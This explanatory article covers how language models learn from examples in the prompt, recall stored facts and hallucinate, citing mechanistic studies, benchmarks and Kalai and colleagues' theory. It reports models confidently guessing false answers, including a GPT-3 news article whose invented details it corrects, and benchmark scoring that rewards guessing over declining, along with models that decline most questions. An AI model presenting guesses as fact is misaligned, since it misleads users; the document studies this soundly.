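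Examples conveyed the rules to some extent. When de Wynter replaced the words of the instructions with random ones, accuracy started low, sometimes at zero, but with enough examples it came close to the accuracy with real instructions. The best averages usually needed 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful people often associate with few-shot prompting. With that many examples, their order mattered little, whereas Zhao and colleagues and Lu and colleagues had found that it had large effects with four.

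The learning was fragile, however. Accuracy fell as the test strings became less like the examples, and it fell about three times as steeply with step-by-step reasoning as with most other prompts. GPT-4o also did as well or better, on average, when every example had the answer "no", even though such examples cannot show where the line between "yes" and "no" falls. De Wynter concludes that the models pick up statistical regularities of the prompt more than the relations that define the task, and that this counts as learning in the mathematical sense but is not robust. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024 and left out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do better. Gupta (2025), in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, found a similar weakness. On randomly generated artificial languages, language models did worse than n-gram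 models, which only count which symbol has followed the last few symbols.

Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, can learn rules in context when trained to do so. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained them from scratch on prompts of input-output pairs from random linear functions. Given pairs from a new function, the networks predicted further outputs about as well as least squares, the standard statistical method. In Todd et al. (2026), *In-Context Algebra*, transformers trained on symbols with no fixed meaning developed several strategies, such as copying known answers and ruling out impossible ones. The training in both studies rewarded learning from the prompt, whereas pretraining on ordinary text rewards it only where it helps to predict the next token. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning in pretrained models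 goes beyond memorisation but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

### Induction heads

These experiments examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Other researchers have traced how information moves inside the model from the examples to the answer.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt. The calculation passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every list. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one token's list to another's. For each token, a head computes a "query" from the token's own list and compares it with a "key" computed from each earlier token's list. The better the match, the higher the score *s*. The head then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

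weight of token j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

An attention head adds a mixture of "values" from the other tokens to the current token's list of numbers, in proportion to its attention weights. A Qwen3 model with four billion parameters has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in total.

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described the induction head, a kind of head that helps a model continue patterns. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Suppose a story mentions "Ruth Zorp" and "Ruth" comes up again a page later, with each name a single token. A head in an early layer has already recorded in the list for "Zorp" that the previous token was "Ruth". At the second "Ruth", the induction head's query matches that record, so most of its weight goes to "Zorp". The head copies the name forward, which makes "Zorp" a likely next token. This works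 for a surname absent from the training text because the head uses only the order of tokens in the prompt. Induction heads appear fairly suddenly during pretraining.

This kind of copying is useful in a few-shot prompt, where every line has the same layout. But a new review does not repeat the words of any example, so the model has to match on something more abstract to label it.

### Function vectors

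Eric Todd and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads carries a compact representation of the task, which they called a function vector. At about the same time in 2023, Roee Hendel and colleagues described a similar object, the task vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) describe how to extract a function vector in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

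The researcher starts with a task such as naming the capital of a country and writes many prompts with ten examples each. As the model answers them, a program records the output of every attention head at the last token and averages it over the prompts. The researcher then shuffles the answers among the examples, so that Japan might go with Santiago, and the prompt no longer conveys the task. Next, the program runs the shuffled prompts again, but replaces the output of one head with its average from the good prompts. The score of the head is the gain in the probability of the correct answer:

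score = p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

A few heads score highly across many tasks. Davidson and colleagues added up the top 20 heads' average outputs for the task to get a single list of numbers, the function vector. When they added this list to the last token's numbers about a third of the way up the layers, the model performed the task despite the shuffled examples. Todd and colleagues had shown that a function vector can also work in a prompt with no examples.

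A function vector for capitals is the same for every country, and it can make the model name a capital that none of the examples mentioned. The simplest explanation is that the vector activates an ability already in the weights, which is consistent with task recognition.

Davidson and colleagues also extracted function vectors from prompts that had a written instruction instead of examples. In the best models, these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on questions that came with neither instruction nor examples. But the models used mostly different attention heads for examples and instructions. Of the top 20 heads for each, only seven were shared in the Llama models with three billion weights and four in those with eight billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which may partly explain why combining an instruction with examples works well.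 Some of the benefit may come simply from adding a larger vector, because adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases.

In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in 12 models. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so learning simple copying may help models develop the more abstract mechanism.

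### A circuit for invented labels

A function vector can name a familiar task, but it does not explain how a model links "foo" with praise. Gao and Gao traced this process in three base models with three to four billion weights. Their prompts contained up to 12 short sentences with one of two labels each, followed by a new sentence:

```
The plumber never turned up. → bar
Our daughter loved the puppet show. → foo
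...
The hotel room smelled of damp. →
```

The steps below are those of Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely.

1. About 20 heads in the middle layers add to each label token the class of the sentence before it, here favourable or hostile. The list for a label token then holds the class, which works as a key, and the identity of the label, which works as a value.
2. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect labels that have occurred before. Other heads pass this signal to the last token.
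3. Two heads work out the class of the new sentence.
4. About 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare that class with the keys and copy the labels whose keys match.
5. Heads in the last six layers turn the copied labels into a high probability for the answer.

The readers resemble induction heads that match on the class of a sentence instead of on an identical token.

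Gao and Gao tested each step by changing one thing in a prompt and copying the resulting activations into a run on the original prompt. Replacing one example's sentence with one of the opposite class, but keeping its label, lowered the margin for the original answer by 2.87, of which 2.35 went through the keys of the label tokens. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, 86% of the effect went through the values. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08.

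The signal about repeated labels turns copying on. Most text contains no examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Without a repeated label, the readers put most of their weight on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. This may partly explain why a single example sometimes does little. Copying depends less on the signal in some models. On prompts without repeats, Qwen3-4B produced a label 10% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 67%.

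About two dozen other heads reduce the model's preference for the most recent label. When Gao and Gao disabled them, the margin nearly tripled, but the model then favoured that label. The smaller models therefore seem to contain a partial correction for this bias, which Zhao and colleagues had already measured in GPT-3's outputs.

No single head is essential. Disabling any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09, while disabling 20 together lowered it by 0.74. Gao and Gao identified 189 heads that matter at the last token. When only those heads worked normally at that token, the model did at least as well on invented labels as the whole model. When they were replaced with a random set of the same size, the model lost most of the margin.

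The circuit involves both task recognition and task learning. The link between "foo" and praise comes from the prompt and disappears with it, while the ability to tell praise from complaint comes from the weights. Examples cannot create a distinction that the weights do not supply. Gao and Gao found several rules that their models never picked up, however many examples they gave, such as rules about the third letter of a word or about digits. When they inserted the missing class signal by hand, accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 71%, so the rest of the circuit could use the signal. GPT-3's failure to reverse words after a hundred examples may have a similar cause.

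These results cover tasks that sort short sentences into two categories. Gao and Gao found the same parts in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-3 was far larger, and outside researchers cannot check whether it worked the same way because OpenAI never released its weights.

### Why common tasks work

The mechanisms depend on the model's training text. In Xie and colleagues' synthetic experiments, in-context learning appeared only when that text mixed several kinds of document, each internally consistent. Examples did not help a model pretrained on documents from a single concept, because it had never had to infer which concept a document came from. Nor did they help a model pretrained on random sequences, which contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

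The web is such a mixture, with phrase books, glossaries, quizzes with answers, product reviews with star ratings, lists of countries and capitals, and grammar exercises with corrections. In many of these, one line shows how to complete the next. A model predicting such text reduces its error by working out what the lines have in common, so pretraining rewards it both for knowing the tasks and for recognizing them quickly. Gao and Gao examined versions of two open OLMo-2 models saved at different points in pretraining and found that the circuit formed in stages. It first gained the ability to copy a repeated label, then to hold back when no label repeats, and finally to match by class. The smaller model, with one billion weights, never reached the last stage and never learned the task.

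A few examples can be enough for a common task such as translation, because the task has a high prior probability and the weights already contain the procedure. A rare task has a lower prior probability, so the examples must provide stronger evidence for it. If the weights cannot compute a rule, examples of it may not help at all. Factual questions are extremely common in the training text. After "Japan → Tokyo" and "Chile → Santiago", a model will almost certainly answer "Egypt →" with the name of a city, but which city depends on what its weights hold about Egypt.

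## How the model recalls facts, and what examples add

Whether a model completes "Egypt →" with "Cairo" depends on how often the pretraining text linked the two names and how well the prompt cues the answer.

### How a fact enters the weights

Pretraining has no separate step for learning facts. A sentence such as "Dante was born in Florence" shifts the weights only slightly, and later text shifts them again, so a single mention usually has little lasting effect. Hundreds of mentions in biographies, travel guides and school notes shift the weights repeatedly in the same direction. They also link the two names in many wordings, which helps because a user is more likely to ask "In what city was the poet Dante born?" than to type the opening of an encyclopaedia sentence.

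Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, followed this process in a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. They trained it on artificial encyclopaedia entries about 256 subjects, each with eight kinds of attribute standing for things like a landmark's country or year of construction. The model first learned which kind of attribute should come next, and only later which value belonged to the subject. Early in training, it would have given some country for every landmark, but not reliably the right one.

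### Frequent facts and rare ones

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how often a fact must appear in the training data for a model to recall it. Their program identified the people, places and things named in 2.1 terabytes of text, including the training data of several open models. For each test question, it counted the documents that named both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. With four worked examples in the prompt, BLOOM, an open model about the size of GPT-3, correctly answered 25% of the trivia questions that had about 10 matching documents and over 55% of those that had about 10,000.

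Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only a third of these documents contained enough information to answer the question. Ten matching documents would therefore include about three that state the fact.

Questions about rare facts were not harder for people. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them agreed most often on the questions with the fewest matching documents. To test whether the number of matching documents affects a model's accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion weights twice, the second time after deleting every document that matched a sample of questions. This removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, and both did badly on questions that had few to begin with.

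Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page, which requires no access to the training text. They generated 14,000 questions from a public database of facts, covering 16 kinds of relationship, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. Text-davinci-003, then the newest GPT-3 model, answered 35% correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it answered 19% correctly, only slightly more than open models with 6 billion weights (15%) and 20 billion weights (16%). Extra size helped mostly with subjects whose pages had more than 10,000 views a month. The comparison may be slightly unfair to text-davinci-003, because the researchers gave the open models 15 examples per prompt but the GPT-3 models none, to save money.

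Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to BLOOM's accuracy on rare facts at different model sizes and extrapolated it. They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3, to do well on questions about such facts. The estimate assumed that only size would change, and the results of newer models suggest it was too pessimistic.

### GPT-3's closed-book scores

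Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 three sets of closed-book questions. Natural Questions contains queries people typed into Google, WebQuestions is a similar but smaller set, and TriviaQA comes from quizzes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and its last column divides the zero-shot score by the few-shot score.

| Question set | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Zero-shot ÷ few-shot |
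|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 0.49 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 0.90 |

Examples doubled the score on Natural Questions and nearly tripled it on WebQuestions. The examples were other questions with their answers, picked at random, and would rarely have contained the fact the test question asked for. So apart from lucky guesses, the additional correct answers must already have been in the weights, but GPT-3 had failed to produce them without examples.

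Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions in WebQuestions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text, and that the examples let the model adapt. They thought the same might be true of Natural Questions, which asks for very fine details from Wikipedia and so may have tested the limits of what GPT-3 could store. Without examples, a base model may follow a question with another question, which counts as a wrong answer even if the model has stored the right one. Quiz questions followed by short answers are common on the web, which would explain why examples helped so little on TriviaQA.

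A simple formula separates storing a fact from producing it:

accuracy = k·e + (1 − k)·g

Here k is the share of the answers that the weights store, e is the chance that the model produces an answer it has stored, and g is the chance that it correctly guesses an answer it has not stored. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3 stored 40% of the answers to Natural Questions and never guessed correctly, so that k = 0.40 and g = 0. If e is 0.35 without examples, accuracy is 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%. If examples raise e to 0.75, accuracy rises to 0.40 × 0.75 = 30%, although the model has gained no new facts. Both accuracies are close to the real scores.

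Other values fit equally well. With k = 0.60, a rise in e from 0.24 to 0.50 gives almost the same two scores. If guesses are negligible, the last column of the table doesn't depend on k, because k cancels out when one score is divided by the other, leaving the ratio of the two values of e. Since e cannot exceed 1, GPT-3 without examples produced at most 49% of the answers it had stored for Natural Questions, 35% for WebQuestions and 90% for TriviaQA. For the same reason, the weights must have stored at least 30%, 42% and 71% of the answers, which are the few-shot scores.

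The true shares were probably higher. T5-11B, a Google model with a sixteenth as many weights, scored 34.5% on Natural Questions after fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, against GPT-3's 29.9%. If GPT-3 stored at least as many answers as the smaller model, it failed to produce some of them even with examples.

Some of the gain may have come from better guessing. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often guess a person's nationality from the name, or answer "red" when asked for a colour. Examples can raise g by showing what kind of answer to give. But with 60% of the answers missing from the weights, g would have to rise from zero to about 0.27 to account for the whole gain on Natural Questions, which is implausible for questions about particular names and dates. For a fact that never entered the training text, k is zero and accuracy depends only on g.

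### Evidence that examples bring out stored content

The formula assumes that examples can raise e without changing k. Golchin and colleagues tested a similar idea with the wording of published datasets instead of facts, and found that examples bring out memorised training data. They split a dataset item in two, gave the model the first piece and asked for the second. The prompt also contained 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 other items from the same dataset, split in the same way. They counted a completion as memorised if it matched or nearly matched the original text.

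One item was the question "Who released the Internet worm in the late 1980s?", cut after "the". With 25 other items above it, the model completed the question with "1980s", and with 100 it wrote "late 1980s", exactly as in the dataset. Other near matches also became exact as the number of items grew. The other items did not contain the missing words, so the text must have come from the weights. But the other items were an unusually strong cue, because they came from the same dataset and may have been near the missing text in the training data. Examples from a different source might help less.

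Vasudeva and colleagues separated storage from recall more cleanly, because they knew exactly which facts their network had stored. After pretraining on the artificial entries, it could complete a sentence about a subject with the right attribute. They then tested it with bare pairs, on the pattern of this prompt:

```
Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,
```

The answer is "Greece". The network isn't told that the pairs are about countries, so it has to infer this from the examples and then recall the stored fact. It answered almost none of these prompts correctly, so k was high and e was close to zero.

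The researchers then fine-tuned the network on such pairs for half of the subjects. Afterwards, it could also complete pairs for the other half, although the fine-tuning had included no facts about them. For those subjects, k had stayed the same and e had risen. The examples now produced a compact representation inside the network of the kind of attribute they shared, much like a function vector. The representations of different attributes became easier to tell apart as the number of examples grew.

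GPT-3 needed no fine-tuning to use example pairs, probably because lists of several subjects are common on the web. The artificial entries in the experiment never contained such lists. The experiment also used a tiny network and invented data, so it shows that a model can store a fact without being able to recall it, but not to what extent this happened in GPT-3.

### Stored and recalled facts in current models

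Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately in 13 newer models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test storage, they gave each model the article's text up to the answer and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

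To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions, each of which the model had to answer correctly more than half the time. Two questions, worded differently, gave the band and asked for the club, and the other two gave the club and asked for the band.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26–34%, so e was roughly two thirds to three quarters for these models. The definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions correctly. The facts also came only from Wikipedia, which developers tend to favour in training.

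Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results without reasoning. The last row is the product of the first two.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored (k) | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled (e) | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| All facts recalled (k × e) | 84% | 60% |

Storage accounts for only about three points of the 24-point difference in the last row, and recall accounts for the rest. The two 2022 studies attributed poor results on rare facts mainly to a failure to store them. That was probably right for many models of the time, and it still holds for small ones. The version of Google's Gemma 3 with one billion weights failed to store 85% of the facts, while the version with 27 billion failed to store 23%. Calderon and colleagues did not test GPT-3, so the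 share of facts it failed to store is unknown.

Across the four questions, rewording had no significant effect on recall in any of 104 statistical tests, but changing the direction did. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the article's direction and 74% in reverse, a weakness other researchers had called the reversal curse. When the models could choose from a list of answers, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. This suggests that the models had stored the link both ways, although other researchers had often assumed that models learn a fact in one direction only.

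Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In models trained to do this, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but not recalled, and only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. The gap supports the idea that reasoning helps a model find a stored answer more often than work one out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning brought out answers the model could otherwise hardly ever reach, even on questions that involve only one fact. However, false statements in the reasoning made a false final answer more likely.

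Reasoning models do not necessarily recall facts from their weights well by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Telling the models to think step by step improved their recall, though they need no such instruction in mathematics. Further training with rewards for correct answers also improved it. Like the examples in GPT-3's prompts, the instruction helped the models recall more of the facts already in their weights.

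Public tests of closed-book questions usually report accuracy alone, which combines k, e and g. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up an OpenAI test and reduced it to 1,000 short questions, such as the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Without search or other tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% correctly, GPT-5 50.9% and GPT-4o 34.4%. The researchers deliberately kept questions that earlier models got wrong, so the scores reflect recall of difficult facts, not of facts in general. In December 2025 Google DeepMind reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on the same test, against 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

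A model's readiness to answer also affects its score. Claude Opus 4 attempted about a third of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, about the same rate as GPT-5, but it got only 19.2% of all the questions right. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own *SimpleQA Verified* leaderboard, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions when given only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 the group began adding a short instruction that starts "This is a guessing game, not a test." Across the models it retested, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%. Few-shot examples may have had a similar effect on GPT-3, since every example gives an answer.

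Other tests reward a model for declining when it is unsure. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 specialist questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, and instructed models to answer only when confident. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions, so a model that declines every question scores zero. In November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but both also gave many wrong answers. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, which was only 4.8.

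By autumn 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached an accuracy of 68% and Gemini 4 Carbon a net score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The improvement is larger than it looks, because the new version drops questions that had become too easy. Recent events play little part in these scores, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. Almost all of the answers could have appeared in the training text of even a model with an earlier cutoff.

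## When the fact was never in the training text

Marlow, an invented hardware wholesaler, has an expense policy that lets a team leader approve purchases of up to €750 without a director's signature. Like the €140 hotel limit, this figure appears only in an internal document, and no model's weights contain it. An employee asks GPT-3 what the purchase approval limit is.

### Three prompts about one limit

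The question alone gives the model nothing to go on except what firms generally do:

```
Marlow, expense policy
Up to what amount can a team leader approve a purchase alone? →
```

A base model might continue with a sum, a vague sentence or another question. Five examples about Marlow's other rules make a sum far more likely:

```
Marlow, expense policy
How soon must staff submit a claim? → Within 30 days
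Which class of rail ticket can staff book? → Second class
Who approves trips outside Europe? → The finance director
How long must staff keep receipts? → Two years
What is the rate for using a private car? → €0.30 per km
Up to what amount can a team leader approve a purchase alone? →
```

The model will probably answer "€500" or "€1,000", because many firms use round limits like these. The answer will look just like the five correct answers above it, so the employee can't tell that it is a guess.

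In the last prompt, one of the examples happens to mention the limit:

```
Marlow, expense policy
Why did the finance office return the order for a €900 printer? → It was above the €750 that a team leader can approve alone
How soon must staff submit a claim? → Within 30 days
Up to what amount can a team leader approve a purchase alone? →
```

Here the model only has to find the figure and copy it.

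### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that the limit could be any multiple of €50 from €50 to €1,000, and that nothing in the weights or the prompt makes one of these 20 sums likelier than another. Let p(a) be the probability that the sum a is the true limit, given everything in the weights and the prompt. Let q(a) be the probability that the model answers a. The model's choice can depend only on the weights, the prompt and chance, so its probability of being right is

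accuracy = Σ_a q(a) · p(a) ≤ max_a p(a)

The sum is an average of the p(a) values weighted by q(a), so it cannot exceed the largest p(a). Every p(a) is 1/20, so the maximum is 5%. A model that always answers €500 scores 5%, and so does one that picks one of the 20 amounts at random. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also applies to a larger model or a person.

Examples can change q. If GPT-3 answers the bare question with another question, its accuracy is zero, and five examples may raise it to 5%. To raise it further, the examples would have to change p. The rail ticket example is equally likely to appear in the prompt whether the limit is €200 or €750, so by Bayes' rule it leaves all 20 probabilities unchanged, as would a thousand examples of this kind. In the earlier accuracy formula for closed-book questions, k is zero, so accuracy cannot exceed the highest possible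 value of g.

Firms choose some limits more often than others. Suppose the model has learned from published policies that a fifth of firms set the limit at €500, and that the other 19 sums share the remaining 80% equally. The model can then be right at most 20% of the time, by always answering €500. If it instead picked each sum as often as firms do, it would be right 0.2² + 19 × (0.8/19)² = 7.4% of the time. Better examples or less random sampling could therefore nearly triple its score without giving it any information about Marlow.

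### Missing answers that examples can supply

The ceiling on accuracy rises when the examples help narrow down the answer. If several examples give other Marlow limits, all multiples of €250, the team leader's limit is probably €250, €500, €750 or €1,000. If those four sums are equally likely, the ceiling is 25%.

Examples can also reveal a rule that produces the answer. Marlow might build its product codes like this:

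```
Steel bracket, 40 mm → SB-040
Copper pipe, 15 mm → CP-015
Oak shelf, 900 mm → OS-900
Zinc hook, 60 mm →
```

A model can get the code ZH-060 right even if the code has never appeared in any text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls facts that follow from rules systematic, such as the fact that 572 is less than 120,523. GPT-3's three-digit sums were systematic too. Arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, don't follow from any rule a model could learn. If Marlow numbered its products in order of purchase, the codes would also be arbitrary, unless the prompt gave the order. The model must also be able to apply the rule, which GPT-3 could not do with reversed words.

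Brown and colleagues tested a case in which the prompt contained the fact itself. They defined a made-up word, such as "Gigamuru", and asked GPT-3 to use it in a sentence. Earlier examples in the prompt defined other made-up words and used them in sentences. These examples demonstrated the task, but only the definition of "Gigamuru" gave its meaning.

Some prompting guides claim that examples can do more than this. *Stop Fine-Tuning Everything* (superorange0707, 2025), a post on the technology site HackerNoon, recommends using three to five examples to "inject" recent or specialist knowledge into a model without fine-tuning. Its main case is a 2025 subsidy for electric cars. In its three examples, a battery car with a range of 500 km and a plug-in hybrid with 520 km qualify, but a battery car with 480 km does not. The model then has to decide whether a battery car with 530 km qualifies.

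This should work, and "inject" is a fair word for it, because the person who wrote the example answers already knew the 500 km threshold and the £15,000 subsidy and stated both. If the answers said only "eligible" or "not eligible", the amount would be missing, and the examples would show only that the threshold is above 480 km and no higher than 500 km. The model would then have to guess whether a car with a range of 490 km qualifies. superorange0707 also advises stating the rule once in plain words if a model just repeats the examples. Examples can then show how to apply the rule to awkward cases, which matters for the medical and legal guidelines that the post also discusses, but the threshold itself must still appear in either the rule or the examples.

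### A convincing article about a church

GPT-3 will usually give Marlow's employee a sum even though it has no basis for one. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. The prompt encourages a guess because all five examples end in a definite answer rather than "I don't know". Pretraining does too, because it trains the model to produce text like what people have written, and people who write down an expense policy normally know what it is.

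The result can be hard to detect. In Brown and colleagues' test of machine-written news, readers had the most trouble with an article about the United Methodist Church, which only 12% of their judgements identified as machine-written. GPT-3 wrote it from a headline about a "historic split" and a subtitle saying that opponents of gay marriage would form their own denomination. The table compares some of the details it added with what happened.

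| GPT-3's article | What happened |
|---|---|
| The church agreed to split after two days of debate | A group of 16 church leaders and campaigners negotiated for months and published a proposal in January 2020, which the church's General Conference still had to approve |
| Delegates voted in May to strengthen the ban on gay clergy | They did so in February 2019 |
| Those who opposed the stricter rules would leave | The plan was for conservatives who supported the rules to leave |
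| The new church would be called the Christian Methodist denomination and would exist by 2020 | Conservatives launched the Global Methodist Church in May 2022 |
| In 1968 about a tenth of members left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church | In 1968 that church merged with the Methodist Church to create the United Methodist Church |
| The church has 12.5 million members | This was about right for its worldwide membership |

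GPT-3's training data could not have included the details of a proposal published after the cutoff. The February 2019 vote came before the cutoff, and GPT-3 described it correctly except for the month. The 1968 merger is in Wikipedia, but GPT-3 described it as a split, perhaps because the headline was about one. The article also contradicted its subtitle by saying that the wrong side would leave the church.

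### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala showed that a calibrated language model would sometimes hallucinate even if its training text had no errors. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a calibrated language model produces each kind of statement about as often as it occurs in real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards probabilities that match the real frequencies.

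Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays: four about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about three private people. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items that occur exactly once in the sample. Here that share is 3/10, so about 30% of further birthday statements should be about people who are not in the sample. A calibrated model must therefore give about 30% of its probability to birthdays that are not in its training text. It cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

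Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the theory to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose question appears only once in the training text, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training statements, and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. In the paper's birthday example, if 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 364 wrong dates, 100 million training statements and perfect calibration, the full formula gives 18%.

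Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. A calibrated model would give that answer as often as it appears in the text, but any other answer it gave about an unfamiliar person would still be a guess.

The general proof turns the language model into a judge that has to tell true statements from false ones. The judge calls a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. Half of its test consists of true statements and half of random false ones. Kalai and colleagues showed that

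error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's error rate) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of acceptable answers. For Marlow's limit there are 19 wrong sums, and a model with no information gives each of the 20 sums a probability of 1/20. That is below the threshold of 1/19, so the judge calls every sum false and is wrong on half of its test. If a sum is the only acceptable reply, V is 1 and δ is zero, and the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/19, or 94.7%. The direct argument gave 95%.

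Training text names most capitals many times, so s is close to zero and the theory predicts no unavoidable errors on them. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, yet models have often invented them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the theory published in *Nature*, suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. That would be a failure of storage or recall, which more training or a better model could reduce.

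### Is hallucination inevitable?

Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala wrote that readers should not take hallucination to be inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids it by answering only with a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly calibrated, because real text is full of statements that it would never produce. The bound therefore applies to base models such as GPT-3, and later training can reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. OpenAI's multiple-choice tests of GPT-4 are consistent with this, since the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it.

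Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. The theory assumes that all the training data are true, so any false statement must be an innovation. Conversely, if no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than any other, and only one in 365 is true, as with birthdays, then on average 99.7% of innovations are false.

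Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, the bound shrank as the training data grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the amount of data. To avoid hallucinating, a model has to stop making new statements about arbitrary facts, whether or not it is calibrated.

These proofs assume that unseen statements are indistinguishable, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for Marlow's product codes. The code ZH-060, for example, would be both an innovation and correct. The definition of hallucination also matters, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on one. In this framework, a hallucination is anything outside the source that produced the training data, whereas Kalai and colleagues mean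 a plausible falsehood.

### Scores that reward guessing

Models still guess after developers have trained them to be helpful and honest, and the theory of pretraining does not explain why. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests on which developers compete. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at Marlow's limit then earns 0.05 points on average, and declining earns nothing, so a model that wants a high score should always guess. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. Answering with a probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

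p > L / (1 + L)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If the penalty is three points, the threshold is 75%. A model that is only 5% likely to be right should decline even if the penalty is a tenth of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave very little.

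They also tested a simple safeguard on all 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, the OpenAI test on which *SimpleQA Verified* is based. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they did not. The table shows the breakdown of replies, calculated from the scores that Kalai and colleagues published.

| Model | Right / wrong / declined, normally | Right / wrong / declined, with the safeguard |
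|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% / 1% | 61% / 9% / 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% / 7% | 42% / 14% / 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% / 4% | 36% / 15% / 49% |
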